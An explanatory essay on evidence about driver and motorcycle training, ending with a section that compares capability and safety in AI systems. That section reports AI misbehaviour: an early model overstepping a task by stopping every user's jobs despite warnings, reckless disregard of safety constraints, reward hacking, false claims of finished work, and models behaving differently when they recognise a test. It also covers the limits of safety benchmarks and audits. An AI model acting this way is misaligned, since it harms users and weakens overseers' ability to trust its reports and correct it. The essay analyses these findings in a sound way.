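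Lund and Williams offered two explanations for why violations fell and crashes did not. Violations may have fallen only on drivers' records, since in some places a driver who attends a course can have a ticket removed. Or drivers may really have changed, but too little to affect their crashes.

The second explanation is more plausible because violations and crashes are only weakly related. Suppose drivers average 0.5 recorded violations and 0.1 crashes a year, and the correlation between the two is 0.18, the figure af Wåhlberg gives. Each extra violation is then associated with about 0.07 extra crashes. A 10% cut in violations, or 0.05 per driver, would prevent about 4% of crashes, even if the correlation arose entirely because violations cause crashes. By the method in the first section, a study would need about 9,600 crashes among untrained drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction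 this small.

Struckman-Johnson, Lund and colleagues (1989) disagreed with this explanation in a later review, *Comparative effects of driver improvement programs on crashes and violations*. They looked at 65 studies of courses, letters and other measures and found 19 adequate. The measures generally reduced violations, but their effect on crashes was unpredictable and sometimes harmful, and the reviewers concluded that low statistical power did not account for this. Usami (2016) cites one American study that found the opposite of the usual pattern. When individual results vary this much, the best guide is a pooled estimate from many randomised trials.

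### What the Cochrane review covered

The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned such an estimate because it was paying for its sales representatives to take courses and wanted to know whether the courses worked. The result was the review by Ker and colleagues described in the first section, which gave a pooled crash ratio of 0.98. The review covers 24 trials from 1962 to 2002, all but one in the United States, with more than 300,000 drivers in total. The table gives the pooled ratios, trained to untrained, with 95% confidence intervals.

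| Kind of education | Traffic offences | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or manual | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 (0.95–1.01) |
| Group sessions | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| One-to-one sessions | 0.95 (0.91–1.00) | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) |
| All kinds | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) | 0.98 (0.96–1.01) |

Meeting with an instructor prevented no more crashes than receiving a letter. The overall figures are also consistent with small changes in behaviour having even smaller effects on crashes. Under the same assumptions as before, 4% fewer offences would correspond to about 1.5% fewer crashes, close to the 2% in the table.

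The review also pooled four trials that reported injury crashes. The ratio was 1.12, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.41, but their results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average means little.

Only one of the 24 trials clearly kept the people enrolling drivers from knowing or influencing which group each driver would join. Other flaws could make a course look more or less effective than it was. A 1962 trial dropped the third of its drivers who did not attend their meeting, which probably exaggerated the course's benefit, since people who skip a compulsory meeting may also be careless drivers. In a 1980 trial, 32% of the drivers who should have been in the control group received the course by mistake. If the course had cut crashes by 10%, this mistake would have reduced the measured effect to about 7%. Small trials also tended to report larger benefits than big ones, which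 suggests that researchers may have left some disappointing small trials unpublished.

A bigger limitation is that the review includes few trials of what people usually mean by advanced driving courses, since most of its trials taught drivers with bad records. The pooled ratio of 0.99 for advanced courses, mentioned in the first section, comes almost entirely from one trial that sent drivers printed material. For advanced group courses alone, the ratio was 0.92 (interval 0.73 to 1.17), which is compatible with preventing a quarter of crashes.

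The people who took those courses were not typical motorists either. One trial was of pupils in the last year of a Michigan high school, and another was of Swedes aged 18 to 24. A third was of people aged 65 to 88, and it measured how well they drove but not whether they crashed. No trial tested one-to-one advanced coaching. The review is therefore strong evidence against sending letters or running remedial classes to prevent crashes, but it provides little evidence about coaching for ordinary drivers.

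Ker and colleagues advised AstraZeneca to cut unnecessary car journeys and make more use of teleconferencing and trains, but they did not claim to have shown that the company's courses were useless. At the Swedish company Televerket, after all, drivers caused far fewer crashes following training or group discussion.

### What a pass in an advanced test measures

The Institute of Advanced Motorists has run a voluntary advanced driving test in Britain since the 1950s. Candidates passed 58% of the 17,910 tests held in its first three years, according to Hansard (1959), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The transport minister said the institute was playing "a most valuable part" in road safety, though nobody had yet published a comparison of crash records.

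In a 1972 study for the government's road research laboratory, Hoinville, Berthoud and Mackie took a random sample of 1,271 people who had attempted an advanced driving test, of whom 737 had passed and 534 had failed. Those who passed had 25% fewer accidents than those who failed, and their accidents tended to be less serious and less costly, according to a report at the time in *Bird's eye view*, The Hawk's column in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*.

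This comparison is better than comparing advanced drivers with the general public, because everyone in it cared enough about driving to take the test. It does not show that preparing for the test made anyone safer, since people who failed may have prepared too. Those who passed may also have been older or more experienced, or may have driven less. The 25% figure is also imprecise. If the drivers who failed had averaged 0.15 accidents each, for example, the 95% interval would run from 45% fewer accidents to 2% more.

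Still, the result suggests that the test measures something relevant to crashes, but this is not mainly exceptional car control. Downing and others asked former official examiners to watch 120 of the institute's tests and mark them by the rules of the ordinary learner test. The two methods gave the same pass or fail result in 103 cases. The advanced test seems to demand much the same driving as the learner test, but for longer. After 30 minutes, 83% of candidates had made no serious or dangerous fault, but after 90 minutes only 52% had made none.

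A pass therefore mostly shows that someone can drive carefully for an hour and a half with an examiner in the car. This takes some skill, but also patience and attention, which have more to do with driving style. Luck also matters. If every candidate had a 20% chance of making a serious fault in each half-hour, 51% would pass, almost exactly the share that did. Because some good drivers fail and some poor drivers pass by luck, the real difference in safety between consistently good and consistently poor drivers could be larger than 25%.

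Studies of the ordinary learner test suggest that drivers who pass a test are not necessarily safe. In *Car driving before and after passing the driving test*, Jenkins reported on a national sample of people who took the test in 1974 and 1975. Younger candidates did best on the test but then had the highest accident rates in their first year. West and Hall found that ratings of British learners' skill predicted whether they would pass, but that their accidents depended more on character. Learners who generally tended to break social rules, or who were tolerant of breaking driving rules, had more accidents over the next year, even after allowing for mileage. Instructors could also predict to some extent who would crash, so advanced examiners may notice similar warning signs.

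### Courses that teach drivers to avoid emergencies

Conventional advanced courses take place on a track or in a car park, where drivers practise swerving, emergency braking and recovering from a slide. Farmer and Wells cite a 2013 review in which Beanland and colleagues examined eight such programmes and found that car handling improved but crash rates did not. Some of the studies suggested that the courses made young drivers overconfident.

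In 2011 Washington and colleagues described a newer and increasingly popular kind of course, a form of insight training. Drivers repeatedly lose control of the car at a speed low enough for them to understand what is happening, and learn to recognise the conditions that lead to a skid.

The Maryland skid-avoidance course was of this kind, and too few teenagers took it to show whether it prevented crashes. Other evaluations are more favourable but measured only attitudes or behaviour:

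- In Israel, a course of four to five hours made drivers see more risk in speeding, sharp turns and wet roads.
- In England, drivers who had a 45-minute coaching session on the road each week for eight weeks improved their speed, steering, following distance, use of mirrors and assessment of hazards.
- In Australia, drivers who took a staged course became more confident that they could avoid hazards, but no more confident in their driving overall.

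The Australian result is close to what the designers of these courses want. If drivers correctly believe they have become better at avoiding hazards, and don't think the rest of their driving has improved too, they have little reason to take more risks.

The effects of these courses may also depend heavily on who teaches them. SWOV describes a Dutch course for young drivers that aimed at insight and self-awareness and ran at two locations. The drivers' attitudes, self-assessment and acceptance of risk improved at one location and got worse at the other. Some evidence links the difference to how strongly people at each location believed in the course. A good result from one enthusiastic team may therefore not be repeated when a government offers the same course everywhere.

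*The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021) updated the evidence for car drivers with a review of 82 publications for New Zealand's transport agency. Most courses with practical lessons on the road or a track either had no significant effect on safety or reduced it, whether researchers assigned drivers at random or let them volunteer. About half the evaluations concerned hazard perception training. Most of these found benefits, but nearly all were small experiments, some with as few as ten people per group, that tested people immediately or a week after training.

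New Zealand wanted the review because the country shortens the restricted licence period for young drivers who take an approved advanced course. Drivers under 25 normally spend 18 months on a restricted licence, which bars them from driving alone between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. and limits their passengers. Course graduates can get a full licence after 12 months. A 2019 evaluation by Schiff found that graduates crashed about as often as other drivers, but graduates who did not shorten their restricted period had 45% lower odds of a crash than untrained drivers.

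Beanland and Huemmer take this to mean that the course may help and that earlier full licences cancel the benefit. Another explanation is that young people who pass up six months of extra freedom are unusually cautious or have little need to drive. The 45% is so much larger than the effects in randomised trials that selection probably accounts for most of it. Their recommendation to abolish the discount is sound either way, because they found no study in which such a discount had improved safety, and most evaluations found harm.

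### Why training might matter more on a motorcycle

About a quarter of the people killed in traffic crashes worldwide are motorcyclists, according to Araujo, Illanes and colleagues (2017). Riders have no seat belt or bodywork to protect them, so a crash that would only dent a car can break a rider's bones.

Riding also takes more control. A car whose front wheels lock under hard braking slides but stays upright, while a motorcycle whose front wheel locks is likely to fall over. Most motorcycles have separate front and rear brakes, and the rider has to divide the effort between them as weight shifts forward. In a bend, the rider must lean the machine at an angle θ given approximately by

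tan θ = v²/(gr),

where v is the speed in metres per second, r the radius of the bend in metres, and g is 9.81 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 50 m, a rider needs to lean about 30° at 60 km/h and about 38° at 70 km/h. A beginner who enters too fast may be afraid to lean that far and run wide into oncoming traffic.

A motorcycle's tyres have to share their grip between turning and braking. If they can provide a total force of 0.9 times the weight of the machine and rider, a rider turning at 60 km/h can still brake at about 0.70 g. In the same bend at 70 km/h, only 0.46 g is left. Better technique helps riders use the grip they have, but entering the bend 10 km/h slower gives them about 50% more braking.

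There are good reasons to expect training to help motorcyclists more than car drivers. But riders also choose their own speed, and someone who has learned to lean with confidence can use that skill to corner faster. Better control also addresses only part of the problem. Vidotto, Tagliabue and Tira (2015), in *Long-lasting virtual motorcycle-riding trainer effectiveness*, note that over half of motorcyclists' deaths in the United States involve another vehicle, and argue that recognising how such collisions develop is more useful than practising last-second manoeuvres.

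### Twenty-three studies and no conclusion

The 2010 Cochrane review *Motorcycle rider training for preventing road traffic crashes*, by Kardamanidis and colleagues, found 23 studies. Only three were randomised trials. Two were trials without random assignment, 14 followed trained and untrained riders over time, and four compared riders who had crashed with riders who had not.

Most of the studies did little to adjust for other differences between trained and untrained riders. This matters a great deal for motorcycle courses, because volunteers may be anxious commuters or enthusiasts who ride fast every weekend. Many studies were small or followed riders only briefly, and many relied entirely on either police records or riders' own reports. Police records miss many falls that involve nobody else, the crashes that better control should prevent.

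Kardamanidis and colleagues could not determine whether training reduces crashes, or which kind of training is best. They noted that compulsory training before the licence may stop some people from finishing the licensing process. Whatever the lessons taught, this would reduce crashes by keeping people off the road, as Louisiana's course requirement did with 15-year-olds.

Other reviewers have been more positive. Araujo and colleagues list training among the measures with evidence of preventing injury and death, along with helmets, protective clothing and penalties for drinking and speeding. The evidence for training should not be ranked with that for helmets, because the studies were weak and their results conflicted. Vidotto and colleagues, for example, cite both a review that found more deaths among riders who had attended safety classes and a study that found fewer or less severe accidents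 among trained riders.

### The VicRide trial

The Australian state of Victoria paid for a much better test. Its VicRide programme coached people who had passed their motorcycle test within the past year. Riders prepared at home, then spent four hours riding on public roads and discussing their riding in a small group with a coach. The designers concentrated on hazard perception and left out most training in machine control because they feared it would make riders overconfident.

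Ivers, Sakashita and colleagues (2016), in *Does an on-road motorcycle coaching program reduce crashes in novice riders?*, recruited 2,399 riders between May 2010 and October 2012. Riders had to own a motorcycle and have ridden at least 500 km on public roads. After a first telephone interview, the researchers randomly assigned them to be offered coaching or to join a control group, which could take the course after the study. They interviewed the riders again after about three and twelve months and obtained police records of crashes and offences. Nearly 90% of riders stayed in the study, and 60% of those offered the coaching completed it.

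The main outcome was whether a rider had at least one crash, either recorded by police or reported by the rider. The table gives the odds in the group offered coaching divided by the odds in the control group.

| Time after the course | Adjusted odds ratio for a crash | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.90 | 0.65–1.27 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 0.78–1.29 |

The twelve-month result makes it unlikely that offering the course lowered the odds of a crash by more than 22%. The range is wider for riders who completed the course. If the offer had no effect on the 40% who did not, dividing the logarithms of the odds-ratio limits by 0.6, as Farmer and Wells did with their own participation figures, gives an interval from about 34% lower odds to 53% higher. The trial is far more informative than the Maryland trial, but a reduction of 10 or 20% among coached riders could have gone undetected.

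The riders' answers to other questions are more interesting than the crash result. Sakashita, Ivers and colleagues (2015), in *A randomised control trial in the state of Victoria, Australia*, the full report to the state, describe five significant differences. Compared with the control group, riders offered coaching

- had fewer near misses,
- rode for more hours in an average week,
- were more confident in their riding skill,
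- were more inclined to blame riders for crashes, and
- reported more speeding.

The researchers made about 40 comparisons on such secondary outcomes, so about two would be expected to be significant by chance, and one or two of the five may be false alarms. But three of them, taken together, are consistent with compensation. The coaching may have taught riders to notice hazards earlier, which would explain the near misses, and they may then have used the extra safety margin to ride faster, so their crash risk stayed the same.

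If that is what happened, VicRide is some of the best evidence that people offset the safety benefit of training by taking more risks, because random assignment rules out the possibility that faster riders were more likely to choose the course. It also contradicts the expectation, supported by McKenna and colleagues' film experiment with car drivers, that learning to see more hazards makes people slow down. Motorcyclists might respond differently from car commuters, who save only a minute by speeding, because many of them ride for pleasure and enjoy the speed itself.

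The speeding result relied on riders' own reports, and a day spent discussing their riding with a coach may have made them more aware of their speeding or more willing to admit it. The same doubt arose about users of the driving app in the Driver2020 trial. Instruments on the motorcycles could have settled the question, but the motorcycle trial did not use them.

The extra riding is a smaller problem for the crash result, since the researchers appear to have allowed for it. But it could make crashes per rider slightly higher than the odds ratios suggest. Under the square-root rule from the section on exposure, 10% more riding would lead to about 5% more crashes.

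The rise in confidence is a problem for those who design courses around insight, because VicRide contained hardly any skill training and confidence rose anyway. Sakashita and colleagues could not tell whether this confidence was unrealistic, because they had measured how good riders thought they were, not their actual skill. About 20% of those who completed the course wanted more advanced skills included, but the researchers advised against adding them until there is a way to teach skill without raising confidence.

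They also advised the state not to introduce the course, either as a condition of getting a licence or as an option. Almost 30% of participants had skipped the preparation, and four in ten of those offered a place had not completed the course, even though the state paid riders $50 for finishing promptly. Riders who had been offered the coaching were willing to pay less for it than riders in the control group were.

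### Better results from courses in hazards

A one-day Dutch course has produced more encouraging results. The course, called "Risk" and run by the Royal Dutch Motorcyclists Association, teaches riders to recognise, analyse and anticipate dangers in traffic. In *Evaluation advanced training course for motorcyclists*, Boele and De Craen followed riders for up to 18 months. In the first few months, those who had taken the course rode more safely and perceived hazards better. A year or more afterwards, they still rode more safely than a control group. SWOV, the researchers' institute, called this remarkable because it knew of no earlier study that had scientifically established a benefit from an advanced rider course.

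The Dutch course resembles VicRide in its aims and length, so it is puzzling that Dutch riders rode more safely afterwards while Australian riders said they sped more. VicRide took only riders in their first year with a licence, who may gain confidence from any extra practice. The Dutch evaluation did not establish an effect on crashes. VicRide riders reported fewer near misses but did not have fewer crashes, so better riding for a year after the Dutch course is promising but does not show that the course prevents injuries.

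Simulators let riders face dangers that an instructor on the road would have to prevent. Vidotto and colleagues tested one with 48 Italians aged 15 and 16. Half had trained on it a year earlier while preparing for their moped licence, and the other half had taken only the usual theory lessons. All had since ridden mopeds on the road. Both groups then rode 12 simulated routes containing 95 dangerous scenes, such as a child running out after a ball.

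A year after their training ended, the trained teenagers avoided more accidents than they had at the end of it, so they had not lost what they learned. The untrained group started at about the same level as the trained group had when it first used the simulator. But the trained teenagers had already seen the same routes and scenes, and some of their advantage may come from remembering them or from being used to the controls. The untrained group also improved quickly, and by its third session it did better than the trained group had in its third session a year earlier. Vidotto and colleagues attribute this to the untrained group's experience on the road.

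The researchers present the experiment as a step towards measuring crashes. If the skill had faded within a year, there would have been little point in following thousands of riders to see whether it prevented crashes. Since it lasted, such a trial would be worthwhile, and it should record how fast the riders go as well as how often they crash.

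## Whether more capable AI systems behave more safely

The riders coached in the VicRide trial may have offset their new skill by riding faster. An AI system that gets better at its tasks should make fewer mistakes and so do less harm, but people may similarly offset that gain by giving it more work, harder work and less supervision. The mistakes it still makes may also do more damage.

### The mountain guide

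In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model, for its language model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far, meaning roughly that it behaved most nearly as the company intended. Yet Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

Anthropic explained this by comparing AI systems to mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous places. The danger of these climbs can outweigh the guide's greater care.

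The experienced guide is more careful than the novice but has greater exposure to danger and a harder task. A good driver whose employer sends them out in the worst weather is therefore a better comparison than the racing drivers, who seem to have liked speed more than other people do.

Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability raises risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it does something wrong. It often works in ways that are harder for an ordinary user to follow. And because it usually does well, users give it more freedom and check it less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* briefly gives only the first reason.

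A simple equation shows how the effects combine. Let n be the number of tasks people give a system, q the share in which it does something harmful, and s the average damage when it does. Then

total harm = n × q × s.

Suppose a new model causes harm a quarter as often per task as the old one, but people give it three times as many tasks and each failure does twice as much damage. Total harm rises by half, because 3 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. DeKalb County's driver education could likewise have lowered crashes per licence holder but raised crashes per student, if it led more students to get licences.

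Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model divides the risk differently, into whether the model attempts a harmful action and whether the attempt succeeds. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. Greater ability may help an AI system succeed when it attempts something harmful, whereas better car control can only help a driver who runs a red light to avoid a collision.

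The guide comparison explains how a better-behaved model could be more dangerous, but it does not show that Mythos Preview was. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during its own use of the model, nearly all involving earlier versions. Comparing that count with those of older models would require knowing how many tasks each model had done and how hard they were, just as comparing drivers' crash counts requires knowing how far they drove and on what types of road.

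Some evidence also suggests that the model's disposition had not improved in every respect. When the testing company Andon Labs told earlier versions of the model to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting, they behaved more aggressively than two older Claude models. Anthropic describes some of the incidents as "reckless", meaning that the model appeared to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints. The term does not generally mean that the model had weighed the risk and accepted it.

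### Later models

More capable AI models do not always behave better in tests than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5 was the most capable model the company had trained, but it came slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a partial recovery.

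| Model, 2026 | Behaviour in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Best so far | Very low, but higher than before |
| Mythos 5, June | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 | Low |

Each of the three was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic (2026) first gave the risk for Mythos 5 as "low" in its summary and later corrected this to "very low". It raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because it was less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not because it had measured an increase in harm. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the rating was still "low" for the next model, in November.

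Other releases fit no simple rule either. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on an automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable model in a less powerful family, gives the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic changed both training and capability between releases, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability. A before-and-after study of a driving reform has the same weakness if the cars and roads also changed.

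The results for Mythos 5.1 are more useful because they separate several kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task. But it cooperated somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did with people trying to misuse it. It declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

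This last change is more like a change in driving style than a change in skill. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 55 right and 15 wrong, while another answers 80 and gets 60 right and 20 wrong. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, both get 40. But someone who acts on every answer will make a third more mistakes with the second model.

### What safety tests measure

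Developers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks, to show that a model is safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as safety advances.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, was each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

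| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

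The first three correlations are higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which is about 0.68. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a developer has done anything for safety beyond building a more capable model.

Greater capability can still make a system safer. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is less likely to mislead people, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but point out that these systems could also do more harm if someone misuses them.

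The lower half of the table is closer to the question about drivers. ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of what is right, while the last two benchmarks test what it tends to do, which is much like the difference between driving skill and driving style. In this sample, the more capable models scored higher on ETHICS but flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark.

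With 26 models, the 95% interval for the sycophancy correlation runs from about −0.84 to −0.37, and it should be wider because several models came from the same developers. On MACHIAVELLI, scores differed little between models despite the negative correlation. These models are far weaker than those of 2026, and developers have since had time to train against flattery. The figures show that good behaviour does not always improve with capability, but they do not show how the two are related in current models.

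A newer problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and another model scored the signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, the score reached the level at which this seemed to affect a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

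Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it treats 32% of test situations as tests, an audit will show harm in 0.68% of them, and if it treats 43% as tests, in 0.57%. The measured rate falls by 16% although the model behaves no better in real use. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the actual effect, so nobody can correct the scores for it. Driving examiners face a similar difficulty, since candidates may drive more carefully when they know they are being tested.

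Tests can also leave out the situations that matter. Anthropic found that, on tests of disposition alone, every version of Mythos Preview it had used seemed less risky than the one before. But its automated audits could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the serious incidents happened, so the company did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them.

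### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, researchers can count crashes on real roads instead of relying on tests. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compared its cars' record over 271 million miles with that of human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises caution about the method.

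The two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If the human figure is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 84%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The main doubt is whether the comparison is fair, especially since Waymo made it.

An outside study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reported crashes than human drivers (WFTV, *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million driverless miles. These rates imply only about 64 Waymo crashes, but that is enough to make a large reduction likely. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer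 Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical, noting that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

Differences in exposure could bias such comparisons in either direction. By Janke's figure, drivers have 2.75 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. If a driverless car used only ordinary streets and the human drivers covered half their distance on freeways, an equally safe car would have 47% more crashes per mile. But a company can make its cars look safer by keeping them away from places and weather they handle badly. The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or new to driving, so the cars' advantage over a sober, experienced driver is probably smaller.

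Even so, there is strong evidence that driverless cars crash less than human drivers. One likely reason is that engineers set the cars' driving style as well as their skill. A person who learns to react faster can use the improvement to drive faster. A driverless car keeps the same speed and following distance unless its designers change them, so it can keep the full safety benefit of faster reactions.

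The company can still use that gain by sending its cars onto harder roads. A good record on their current roads does not show how they will cope on harder ones. Because the fleet runs much the same software, many cars can also make the same mistake, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently.

The crash record shows that a driverless system can be safer than the human drivers it replaces. Because the record compares machines with people rather than different versions of the software, it doesn't show how much safer a system gets as it becomes more capable.

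### How far AI systems resemble drivers

Drivers largely choose how difficult their driving is. Waymo's engineers and managers choose for its cars, within limits that regulators set. A language model is in between, because the user chooses the task but the model often chooses how to do it. In one incident, a researcher gave an early version of Mythos Preview the easy task of stopping one evaluation job on a server. The model chose a dangerous method and stopped similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

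People who supervise a model can also offset its improvement by checking it less carefully, as Anthropic's third reason implies. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in 1% of tasks and a careful user catches 90% of them, so uncaught mistakes affect 0.1% of tasks. A better model makes such a mistake in only 0.25% of tasks, but the user now trusts it and catches only half. Uncaught mistakes then affect 0.125% of tasks, a quarter more than before. The Munich taxi drivers who paid less attention because their anti-lock brakes made them feel safer may have reacted similarly.

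Another difference, which favors AI developers, is that they train skill and disposition together, whereas a driving course starts with someone whose motives are already largely formed. Anthropic changed its training several times in response to the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, and believes the final version behaves much better.

But training that makes a model more capable can also make it behave less safely. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw some "reward hacking", where a model scores well without doing the task as intended. A model that learns such shortcuts as it becomes more skilled may use them elsewhere. It is also hard to change one tendency alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model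 compared, but also refused malicious requests least often. Making a model more willing to help with legitimate requests may also make it more willing to help with malicious ones.

Greater skill should reduce errors more than deliberate violations, so whether it makes an AI system safer depends partly on which of the two the system's harmful actions resemble. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that the model recognised some reckless or destructive actions as breaking the rules while it was taking them. If so, those actions were more like speeding than misjudging a bend, and extra skill alone would probably not prevent them.

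It is less clear whether a model has anything like a driver's confidence. A model has no body to injure, and none of this evidence shows that it feels safe or afraid, so theories that explain how fast people drive by how risky it feels have no obvious counterpart in models. But a model can give a probability that its answer is right, and researchers can measure its calibration, in the same sense as for drivers, by comparing these probabilities with how often it is right.

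Ren and colleagues found that the result depends on the measure. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models. A direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The reason is that, for answers that are simply right or wrong,

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a),

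where c is the model's stated confidence and a is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Only the first term measures calibration, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. One that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of about 0.09.

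More accurate models were therefore not much better at detecting their own errors. Chat models, which get extra training to make them useful in conversation, were also worse calibrated than models without it, a little like the learners whose skid training raised their confidence but not their measured skill. Overconfidence persists in newer models. Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that Mythos 5.2 tends to overestimate the originality of minor changes to existing work.

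As with drivers, researchers have not tested whether confidence affects action. An overconfident model may still stop and ask before doing something it cannot undo, and a well-calibrated one may go ahead despite a known risk. Researchers could test this by changing a model's confidence without changing its ability, then counting how often it takes harmful actions in tasks of equal difficulty.
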